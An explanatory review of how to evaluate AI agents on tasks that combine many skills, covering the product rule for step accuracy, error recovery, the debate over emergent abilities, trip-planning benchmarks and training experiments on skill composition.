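# Evaluating AI capabilities that appear only when many small skills are combined

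## What single-task tests measure and what they leave out

Developers now connect large language models to other software so that the models can search the web, run code or fill in forms, and carry out jobs with many steps. Researchers still evaluate these systems mostly with short tests that each measure one ability. Scores on these tests are an uncertain guide to performance on long jobs. A model can do well on every ability a job requires and still fail the job, while a successor that scores barely higher can finish it. Evaluators want to predict such changes, especially when the job could cause serious harm.

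### Benchmarks and agents

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known older benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. The phenomenon and the score are separate things, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report results as if they were the same, so they credit a model that scores high on mathematics problems with mathematical reasoning in general.

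A language model by itself only turns text into text. It becomes an agent, a system that acts, when it runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as a search for flights on a certain date. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model writes another request. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

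Trip planning is a harmless, well-studied example of a composed task, which an agent can complete only by using several component skills together or in sequence. To plan a family's five-day trip to two cities on a fixed budget, the agent has to search for flights and hotels, compare them, add up the costs and book. Each of these steps uses a component skill, meaning an ability that a tester can check alone with one short task.

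In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 800 such trips around an invented but consistent database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. Their small scaffold gives the model four search tools, a travel-time calculator, a notebook that stores the facts needed for scoring, and a tool for submitting the finished plan, which stands in for booking it. The model can make up to 15 tool calls, not counting uses of the calculator.

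End-to-end success means completing the whole composed task from its starting point, without help at intermediate steps. Step accuracy is the probability of getting one step right. A jump is a sharp rise in end-to-end success while scores on the component skills change little. For example, the share of complete and valid trips might rise from one in five with one model to three in five with its successor, even though the rate of finding a suitable flight rises only from 95% to 97%, and comparison, arithmetic and booking improve by as little.

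### Why most benchmarks isolate skills

Isolated tests are cheap, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes their usual design as text-only tasks that human experts can do in several hours, with output that is easy to grade. Strong models have now exhausted much of what such tests can measure, and Epoch AI advises giving up one of these features, which takes more time and money. For TREK, Qi and colleagues generated 212,530 database records, built five software interfaces and had 15 people vet the reference answers. GPT-5.6, the strongest model they tested, then used about 46,000 tokens (word fragments) per trip, or some 37 million for one pass through the benchmark, and it was among the models that used fewer tokens.

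Single-task tests are also quick to grade. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used it alone. Exact matching works for a letter or a number but not for a five-day itinerary. TravelPlanner, an earlier trip benchmark, used GPT-4 Turbo to convert each free-form plan into a structured one before scripts checked it, so GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes can also affect the agent's score.

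When two models answer the same list of questions, the difference in their scores mostly reflects the models, but agents' scores also depend on the scaffold. This is part of why a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, NAAIMES (2026), excludes agent evaluations, which involve scaffold design, the agent's reliability and the set-up of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs. Testers can make the comparison fair by giving every model the same scaffold. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another trip-planning benchmark, did this for 18 models. However, the resulting scores don't show whether a model would do better with a different scaffold.

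Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. The review covers papers only through 2024, and agent benchmarks have multiplied since, so the share is probably higher now.

Testing skills in isolation also has a scientific use. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who measures a composite ability also measure its parts separately, because a single total is hard to interpret. Epoch AI similarly argues that when an agent fails a whole task, a tester who wants to know why needs some way to check whether the reasoning along the way was at fault.

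### What isolation removes

The writer of an arithmetic question has already decided that the model should do arithmetic. An agent planning a trip must decide for itself what to do and when, such as whether to settle the flights before the hotels, and when to stop searching and start adding up. One of TREK's checks is whether a traveller could physically get from each item in a day's plan to the next in time. GPT-5.6 failed it on 13.3% of trips and the worst model on 93.8%. Every agent had a free calculator that applies the same rule as the scorer, so even the weak models had a way to work out travel times. Presumably they either didn't ask for the figure at the right moment or got it and didn't act on it. A test of arithmetic would not reveal either fault.

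A short question also contains everything needed to answer it, whereas an agent has to remember information from earlier in a task. Trip+ tests this with 153 conversations in which the traveller keeps changing the request. After each message, the benchmark updates a hidden list of requirements by adding new ones, removing cancelled ones and keeping the rest. Chen and colleagues score separately whether the agent incorporated the latest change and whether it kept to all the requirements still in force. Models often lost earlier requirements as the conversation went on. Gemma-4-31B was best at incorporating changes and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview at keeping to earlier requirements, which suggests that these are partly different abilities.

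Isolated tests usually end at the first answer, so they don't measure whether a model can notice its errors and recover from them. A full task can be harder than its separate steps because errors spread. When an agent plans a trip, a wrong date in the flight search can spoil the hotel booking, the budget and the rest of the plan. But an agent that sees the dates clash can search again, which a one-shot question doesn't allow. Epoch AI suspects that when current models slip on a trick question inside a larger real task, they will be better at catching the mistake, even if not on the first pass. If so, component scores can understate end-to-end success as well as overstate it.

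Noticing that a task has no solution is a related ability, and models differ widely in it. Qi and colleagues included 267 trip requests that no plan could satisfy, for example because a named hotel did not exist or the budget was below the lowest possible cost. GPT-5.6 refused and gave the correct reason in 97.0% of these cases, compared with 23.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

Evaluators also can't test every combination of skills in advance, because there are too many. In *SKILL-MIX*, an early attempt to test combination directly, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to write a few sentences on a random topic that showed several randomly chosen language skills at once, such as metaphor and a particular form of argument. Their list of 101 skills gives about 79 million different sets of five. Falcon-180B-Chat did worse on this test than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, although it ranked higher on a popular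 leaderboard of the time. Both models are long out of date. Yu and colleagues also suspected that some developers had trained their models towards the leaderboard, so such reversals may reflect that training as much as weakness at combining skills.

### Three sources of a jump

Small improvements in individual steps can greatly improve performance on a whole task. If a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, and errors at different steps are independent, then raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% raises the end-to-end success rate from about 36% to about 82%. Sufficiently precise tests of the individual steps would show only a slight improvement in nearly all of them.

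A jump can also come from a single missing skill that models acquire last. In TREK, that skill may be meeting a traveller's unstated needs. Many of the benchmark's trips are for a type of traveller, such as an elderly person or a family with children, and the hotels and attractions must have facilities that suit that traveller even though the request does not list them. GPT-5.6 met these needs on only 46.3% of the trips that had any, but it succeeded at least 86.7% of the time on every other dimension that the benchmark checks. It got the whole plan right on 46.2% of the 533 solvable trips. The two figures match partly by chance, since some trips involve no unstated needs. Strict marking does not explain the low total, because no model gained more than one trip when Qi and colleagues accepted 95% on each dimension instead of a perfect score.

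If a successor learned to infer those needs and improved in nothing else, its end-to-end success could rise from 46% to at most roughly 86%, the share of GPT-5.6's plans that a traveller could physically carry out. The jump would surprise a tester who measured only search, comparison, arithmetic and booking, because those four scores would not change. A test of inferring unstated needs would show a sharp improvement, but Qi and colleagues point out that benchmarks built on explicit requests rarely isolate that skill.

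Better coordination of existing skills can have the same effect without any change to the model. The evidence comes from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a plan passes only if it meets all 13 constraints. *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (2025) explains that the benchmark reports both the share of individual constraints met and the share of plans that meet every constraint, so an agent can score well on the first measure and poorly on the second. The benchmark's original GPT-4 Turbo agent passed 0.6% of the time. *TriFlow* (2025) put GPT-4o into a staged workflow that retrieves facts, drafts a plan and revises it up to eight times, and reports pass rates of 96.7% on easy trips, 95.0% on medium ones and 80.0% on hard ones. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports a smaller gap on trips with five or more constraints, from 2.1% for a plain loop of reasoning and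 tool calls to 36.8% for a hierarchy of cooperating agents.

These comparisons are confounded. GPT-4o is a later model than GPT-4 Turbo, and a workflow may include ordinary code that takes over work the model did badly, which gives the system a new skill as well as better coordination. Still, the change of model seems unlikely to explain most of a rise from under 1% to 80% or more. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its scaffold, and somebody may write a better scaffold after the test is over.

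### Thresholds that describe whole tasks

Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). That decision often depends on whether a model could complete a whole harmful task. An explicit example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy that sorts the company's models by risk, with two levels for each area of concern. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too.

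In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can work out a new way to attack hardened (well-protected) targets and carry out the whole attack. Critical thresholds in other areas have a similar form. The threshold for AI self-improvement refers to fully automated AI research, and one of the conditions for biology and chemistry is completing a full production cycle without human intervention. This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI repeated the cyber conditions unchanged in September 2026, although it had promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August.

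Component scores alone cannot show whether a model meets a condition like these, so someone has to judge what the model can do when it combines the skills. A developer who overestimates this ability will hold back a model that could not have done the harm, while one who underestimates it will let the model reach the threshold before the safeguards exist. Underestimation is more likely when the combined ability jumps suddenly, because the component scores just before the jump will look much like earlier ones. Critical safeguards apply during development, so a developer who discovers the ability only at release will already have needed them.

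In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that its new model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

OpenAI based that decision on the combined results of isolated tests and expert assessment. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of developing attacks from flaws that are already public. A perfect score leaves no room to measure further gains, and OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working sequences. OpenAI's summary of the finding closely follows the condition about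 unknown flaws, and it does not report a test in which Astra received only a general goal and carried out an entire attack. Evaluators test that ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can safely attempt a whole attack.

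## How small gains in steps become large gains in whole tasks

Suppose an agent must get n steps right, gets each one right with probability p, and cannot repair a mistake. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is pⁿ. This product rule is the simplest estimate of success on the whole task.

The same rule gives a horizon length, the longest task that an agent completes at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so n = ln(s)/ln(p). In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula by assuming that step accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects an error. They make these assumptions only for the arithmetic and drop them in their experiment with long chains of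 easy steps.

| Accuracy of each step | Success on a 32-step task | Steps at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 97% | 693 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 16 percentage points to success on the 32-step task. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 53 points, even though the improvement per step is smaller.

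When p is close to 1, the half-success horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Cutting errors from 10% to 5% and cutting them from 1% to 0.5% each roughly double the length of task a model can manage, although on a test of single steps the first looks like solid progress and the second looks like noise. Sinha and colleagues calculate the step accuracy a model would need for each successive doubling of its horizon. Starting from 50%, it would need 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and then 99%. Anyone who plotted those scores would think progress was slowing almost to a stop, even though the horizon had grown 64-fold.

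This also means horizon estimates need very precise step scores. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 test questions right, the usual 95% margin of error puts its true accuracy between about 98.4% and 99.6%. The half-success horizon could then be anywhere from about 40 to 180 steps.

A version of the product rule always holds, even when steps are not independent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write the probability of whole-task success as a product in which each factor is the chance of getting through a step given that the task has not failed before it. The product can be wrong if a tester replaces those factors with scores from isolated tests, since a model may do a step better or worse in the middle of a task than it does alone. Wang and colleagues therefore treat pⁿ as only a baseline.

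### One missing skill

When a model's chance of finishing a task is the product of its success rates on each step, a zero on any step makes the whole product zero. Suppose a model does 31 steps of a 32-step task with 99% accuracy each but cannot do the remaining one, so it never finishes the task. If its successor does that step 95% of the time and improves nowhere else, end-to-end success rises from 0% to 70%. A tester who reports only the average score over the 32 steps will see a rise from 96% to 99%.

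Until the agent gains the missing skill, improving the other 31 steps does not raise its end-to-end success rate. This is true however the steps depend on one another, because an agent can't complete the whole task more often than it completes the hardest required step. This upper limit is useful mainly when it is low. If each of the 32 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the limit is 95%, far above the 19% that the product rule gives.

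Lacking a skill makes a model fail the whole task only if the task can't be done another way. An agent that can't use a hotel search tool may still find hotels on a map, which the test's designer may not have considered. So unless the tester has good reason to think a component is unavoidable, a score of zero on it isn't strong evidence that the model will fail the whole task.

### Noticing and repairing errors

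The product rule underestimates success rates when agents can correct their own mistakes. Suppose an agent notices every mistake and gets one more try at the step, with the same chance of success as before. With p = 0.90, both tries fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so effective step accuracy rises to 0.99, and success on the 32-step task goes from 3% to 72%. A scaffold that checks each step and sends the model back to redo the bad ones could produce this whole gain without any improvement in the model.

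But the result depends heavily on how often the agent notices its mistakes. If it notices only half of them, its effective step accuracy is 0.945 and it completes the whole task 16% of the time.

Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged some problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover in general, but it does show that in many failed runs the agents had the information they needed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly argues that agents cannot see their own errors, and proposes an outside signal that locates the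 first error so that the agent can go back to it.

A second try is also unlikely to be independent of the first. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running the now very old GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of this gap is presumably because hard edits are more likely to fail the first time. A tester who assumed that retries were independent would have overestimated how often the agent recovered from a failed edit.

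An agent can still fix some errors several steps after making them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. If the agent never repairs anything, about 5% of runs are still clean after 100 steps, as the product rule gives for p = 0.97. If it has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, about 60% are clean. These numbers are illustrative, but they make it plausible that on long tasks a moderate gain in error recovery could matter more than a similar gain in step accuracy.

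Other errors, such as a message sent by mistake, can't be reversed the way a test database can be restored to its earlier state. Retrying can itself cause such an error. In UndoBench, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated the original action in 53% of trials. For a trip planner, that would mean a second hotel booking.

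### Failures that cluster and steps that interfere

Failures often cluster in the same runs. For example, an agent may make many mistakes in a run where it misreads the request and none in a run where it reads it correctly. The product rule then underestimates the completion rate, because it assumes the mistakes are spread over more runs than they are. In the extreme case, a model with 95% step accuracy makes all its mistakes in 5% of runs, so it completes the 32-step task 95% of the time, while the product rule predicts 19%.

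Less extreme clustering still has a large effect. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with 99% accuracy per step, and half are hard, with 91%. The average is 95% again, but the model completes 39% of the tasks, nearly all of them easy.

Data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, provide evidence for this kind of clustering. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of that time, which is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. The agent's half-life is then the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long (ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5 is 0.32).

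METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, a wider gap than a constant failure rate would produce. Agents failed more of the short tasks and finished more of the long ones than they would at a constant rate.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, though some analysts have drawn that inference. For the type of curve that METR fits, whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) of METR's repeated runs, in which 83% of the sets of runs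 were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Some tasks therefore seem to be much harder for a given model than their length suggests.

The benefit of retrying a whole task also depends on whether the attempts are independent. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, two attempts give it a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. If it instead always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, its success rate stays at 50% after a second attempt.

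The product rule can also overestimate success on a whole task, when doing one part makes a model worse at another. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, picked questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts and put several of them into one prompt. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy on each question was about 7 percentage points lower than when it answered them one at a time. They measured single-question accuracy in separate runs from those used to pick the questions, so picking questions the model had answered correctly by luck does not explain the drop.

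Their explanation is that models reason less about each question when a prompt contains more of them. With ten questions, the reasoning per question typically shrank to about 29% of its original length. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning, and two sets of questions that needed little reasoning showed no such loss. If ten answers are each 99% reliable, a model gets all ten right 90% of the time, but at 92% each it does so only 43% of the time. The questions in these prompts were unrelated and the model answered them all in one response, so an agent that takes a new turn for each step may not cut its reasoning in the same way. The loss is also smaller in easier conditions. Claude Opus 5 lost 0.9 points when given six questions at a time from the full GPQA-Diamond set.

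Zhao found that a model can make more errors on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to apply a list of simple arithmetic operations in order, each to the result of the one before. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to 48 steps. Squaring the 87% success rate would predict 76% for all 48 steps, but the model had already fallen below that by the halfway point. Most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to about the level of a short task. A second open model showed an even larger loss on the steps its short and long tasks shared. Both models are small, and the task involves no tools or decisions,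 so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. In repeated runs of the agent benchmark Toolathlon, which Wang and colleagues cite, an unusual tool call was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next call would be unusual too. If a single mistake already ruins the task, extra mistakes make the product rule underestimate the success rate, because they lower the average step score without causing more runs to fail. If the agent could have recovered from the first mistake, extra mistakes make recovery harder.

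So an agent's true success rate can be above or below pⁿ, and measuring the dependence between steps does not easily turn pⁿ into a limit in either direction. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical bound on the gap between true success and the product of the step rates. For 20 steps at 90% each, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, and so rules out nothing, once the correlation between success at a step and success at everything before it reaches about 0.13. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes independent compounding as a useful starting hypothesis that nobody has confirmed as a law. It finds it more likely that long runs either go well or fail badly, for reasons that researchers can't yet predict.

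### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden gains in language models before agents were common, and much of the argument depends on the same arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays near chance as models grow, then rises well above it.

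Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), repeats figures in which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 1%, 8% and 80%. These models are old by the field's standards, but researchers still argue about them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in ability can come from how answers are scored. Suppose a model's chance of getting a single digit right improves smoothly with size. If it gets credit only when all L digits are right, its score will be roughly that chance to the power L. This is the product rule again, with digits as steps, and it turns a smooth curve into one that looks flat and then rises sharply. Counting the wrong digits in the same answers shows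 steady progress.

They tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct each one, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models got a few answers right, too few for the original test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent appeared under two scores, exact matching and a multiple-choice mark.

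Multiplying the accuracy of each digit can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is a single letter. Wei and colleagues had granted that exact matching could disguise gradual gains, but they called this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice marking has a threshold. The mark is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so that probability can rise for a long time before the mark changes. For LaMDA, an early Google model family, they replaced this mark with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

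Among other objections, Berti and colleagues argue that counting edits is a strange way to measure arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good objection to using edits to measure arithmetic skill. It is weaker against Schaeffer and colleagues' narrower claim that counting edits makes the trend predictable, since a crude score can still be a good early indicator.

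Berti and colleagues' complaint about the graphs seems stronger. After adding test questions, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest, though someone who needs the sums done would still call it a jump. Berti and colleagues also think the BIG-Bench analysis set the threshold for emergence too high by requiring the total improvement across model sizes to be more than 100 times the typical improvement between neighbouring sizes. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on this measure, so the ability would not count as emergent.

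Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that some thresholds are not caused by the scoring method, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They tested three models of different sizes at many points during training and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of its training text. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

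Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exam questions by the probability the model gave to the right answer, which has no threshold. This probability stayed flat, then began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score gave a less clear result, since it was already improving before that point. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean a model is better at the task. That is fair, but it also weakens the Brier score as evidence for Schaeffer and colleagues.

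Du and colleagues found that performance stayed flat for a long stretch and then climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, although Berti and colleagues describe this improvement as abrupt. The flat stretch makes forecasting difficult because scores along it don't show that the improvement is coming.

Newer work in Berti and colleagues' survey, revised since 2025, complicates both positions. Zhao and colleagues (2026; not the Zhao who studied failure rates within tasks) trained hundreds of small models of each size that differed only in their random starting point. Near the critical size, some models had learned the task and others had not, and the two groups remained distinct even on a continuous score. The share of successful models rose smoothly with size. A developer usually trains only one flagship model of a given size, so whether its graph shows a jump may be partly luck. By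 contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of published models on twelve benchmarks and found only gradual and often uneven change, with no sharp transitions.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a graph is not enough to prove a sudden change inside a model. They did not show that sudden changes never happen, and they state in their paper that they are not claiming this. Schaeffer went much further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, attributes some reported jumps to the choice of score, but notes that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal workings.

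### Predicting a jump and living with one

An evaluator can accept all of Schaeffer and colleagues' results and still expect jumps in composed tasks, because end-to-end success is all-or-nothing and is often the right score for a whole task. Partial credit would overstate the value of a travel booking with correct flights but a hotel reserved for the wrong night. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best score depends on what people want, and that people's preferences may have thresholds.

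Their work helps with prediction. In the 32-step task, the product rule turns a step accuracy of 75% into a success rate of about 1 in 10,000, so a tester who runs the task 100 times will almost certainly see only failures. At 90% the same tester will see about three successes, and at 99% about 72. If the tester tracks only end-to-end success, the model seems to go from hopeless to competent over a few releases. But the average number of wrong steps per attempt falls from eight to about three to about 0.3, a trend that someone could have extended in advance.

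The other way to get this warning is to run the task often enough to see the rare early successes, but this is much less practical for agents than for sums. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per trip in TREK, so 10,000 attempts at a single trip would take about 460 million tokens. Evaluators therefore have good reason to look for partial credit within the task, including estimates built from milestones, which are intermediate points that can be checked.

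*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends further checks when an ability seems to jump: using a continuous score where possible, separating easy items from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for measurements inside the model that change before the visible ability does. An ability that still appears suddenly after these checks is much better evidence of a real change in the model.

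However, a smooth score helps predict a new ability only if it measures whatever is holding the model back. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues (2023) that language models learn many small, separate skills, and that larger models learn more of them. If that is right, a task that needs a particular set of skills becomes possible when the model learns the last of them. In the 32-step example with one missing skill, the count of wrong steps would stay near 1.3 per attempt even as the model improved at the other 31. A forecaster who extrapolated from that count would predict that the next model would fail too, and would be wrong if that model had learned the missing step.

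## Training experiments on how models learn to combine skills

The product rule assumes that a model can use its skills together about as well as it uses them alone. This is hard to check on a commercial model because outsiders rarely know which combinations its training data contained. Researchers therefore train small networks on data they generate themselves, or teach existing models invented skills that cannot have appeared in earlier training data. They can then train two otherwise identical copies, one with examples of combined skills and one without, and attribute any difference in how well the copies combine skills to those examples.

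Compositional generalization means combining learned skills in ways not seen in training. SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), is an early test of it. Networks learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When Lake and Baroni held out commands at random, a network carried out more than 99% of them correctly. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on many commands that combined other verbs with words such as "twice". These networks got only about 1% of the new commands that combined "jump" with other words right. They were recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind today's language models, and were trained on no other text.

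### Combinations that appear after their parts

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, had more success with a small image generator. Each image contained a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small, giving eight kinds of image. The model trained on four of them, a base kind and three that each differed from it in one property. A small blue triangle differed from every training image in at least two properties.

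The model first learned to draw the kinds of images it had seen. Around the 20th pass through the data, it could draw images that differed from these in one property, and around the 40th it quite suddenly became able to draw small blue triangles. Okawa and colleagues tracked shape, size and colour separately and found that the model learned colour last, and that this had delayed the combination.

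The researchers scored each drawing by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Part of the steep rise therefore comes from the scoring method, an issue also raised in the dispute over emergent abilities. An average of the three probabilities would have risen smoothly.

A toy formula in the same paper shows how the effect grows with the number of skills combined. It assumes that at each training step a model has probability p of learning each skill it lacks, independently of the others, and that it never forgets one. After t steps, the model has any given skill with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ and all n skills with probability (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. If p is 5%, the model has a given skill 64% of the time after 20 steps but has all of five skills only 11% of the time. After 60 steps, these figures rise to 95% and 79%, gains of 31 and 68 percentage points.

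The delay grows slowly as combinations get larger. With the same p, the model has an even chance of having learned a single skill after 14 steps, all ten skills in a set of ten after 53, and all 100 in a set of 100 after 97. Okawa and colleagues infer that a model's abilities could grow explosively as it keeps learning basic skills.

However, the formula assumes that a model with all the parts can combine them, and in another of their experiments it could not. In the training images, one property value occurred only in small triangles. The model then drew triangles when asked for circles with that value, and further training on additional kinds of image did not fix this. The order of learning mostly held on photographs of faces, with one exception that they attribute to an imbalance in the photographs. They warn against applying any of this directly to large models.

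A model can also lack evidence that connects what it knows. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) studies networks that represent each object as a point in space and each relation as a fixed displacement. The fact that a stands in relation r to b becomes the equation a + r = b. Suppose the true rule is that relation x followed by relation y amounts to relation z. The training data determine this rule only if x + y = z follows from adding and subtracting the training equations. Otherwise, networks can fit every fact perfectly and still differ on whether the rule holds, and more training on the same facts won't settle it.

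In one experiment, the networks learned two separate grids of objects, with no information about where one lay relative to the other. On 80 questions that crossed from one grid to the other, they averaged one correct answer or fewer. Rydel then added a single fact that joined the grids. After 30,000 more passes, the networks answered 78 to 80 questions correctly, depending on their number of layers, while copies that continued training without that fact still got one or fewer.

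Those inferences still took time to appear. After the link, the median one-layer network needed about 24,000 passes to get 72 questions right, and the median three-layer network needed about 2,250. Most linked networks also lost at least one fact they had known, although all but one of those networks later recovered. A tester could not have told from a failing network's score alone whether the network needed more time or a missing fact. Rydel's networks are linear, which makes them far simpler than language models, and it is still unknown whether the theory extends to nonlinear networks.

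### Arora and Goyal's argument about sets of skills

Ordinary text doesn't come with its skills labelled, so a theory of how language models combine skills has to start from something measurable. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal start from how well a model predicts text. They assume that each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills, and that a model that predicts text better can also correctly answer questions about more of the pieces.

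Suppose a model fails to understand a fraction θ of the pieces of text. Because skills are spread across the pieces at random, the failures cannot all be concentrated in a few skills, so the failure rate for most skills is not far above θ. If k pieces are joined into one long text, understanding it requires the skills of all k. The model fails on the long text only if it fails on at least one piece, so its failure rate is at most kθ. Unlike the product rule, this bound does not require failures to be independent. If θ halves, the same bound applies to texts with twice as many pieces.

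Arora and Goyal estimate from published scaling trends that making a model and its training set ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable part of its prediction error. Each tenfold increase should therefore double the size of the sets of skills (k-tuples) that a model can handle at a given level of competence. A thousand skills form about 8 trillion sets of five, too many for most of them to have been in the training text, so a model that is competent on most of these sets must be combining skills in new ways.

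The argument explains why models might get better at combining skills without training aimed at combining them. Its weakest assumption is probably that skills mix at random. Real texts combine some skills constantly and others almost never, and a demanding specialist task may need exactly those skills that are rarely combined. The argument is also about understanding text, which is quite different from carrying out a long task.

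Yu and colleagues' SKILL-MIX test grew out of this theory. It asks a model to combine several randomly chosen language skills in a few sentences. GPT-4 did reasonably well with sets of five skills. Yu and colleagues estimated how often such sets could have occurred in training text and concluded that GPT-4 was probably producing combinations that were not in its training data. The estimate is indirect because they had no access to that data.

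In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Haoyu Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write short texts that each showed one, two or three skills. They then fine-tuned (briefly trained further) existing models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on these texts. The models became noticeably better at combining four and five skills, although the fine-tuning texts combined at most three. They also improved with skills that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning.

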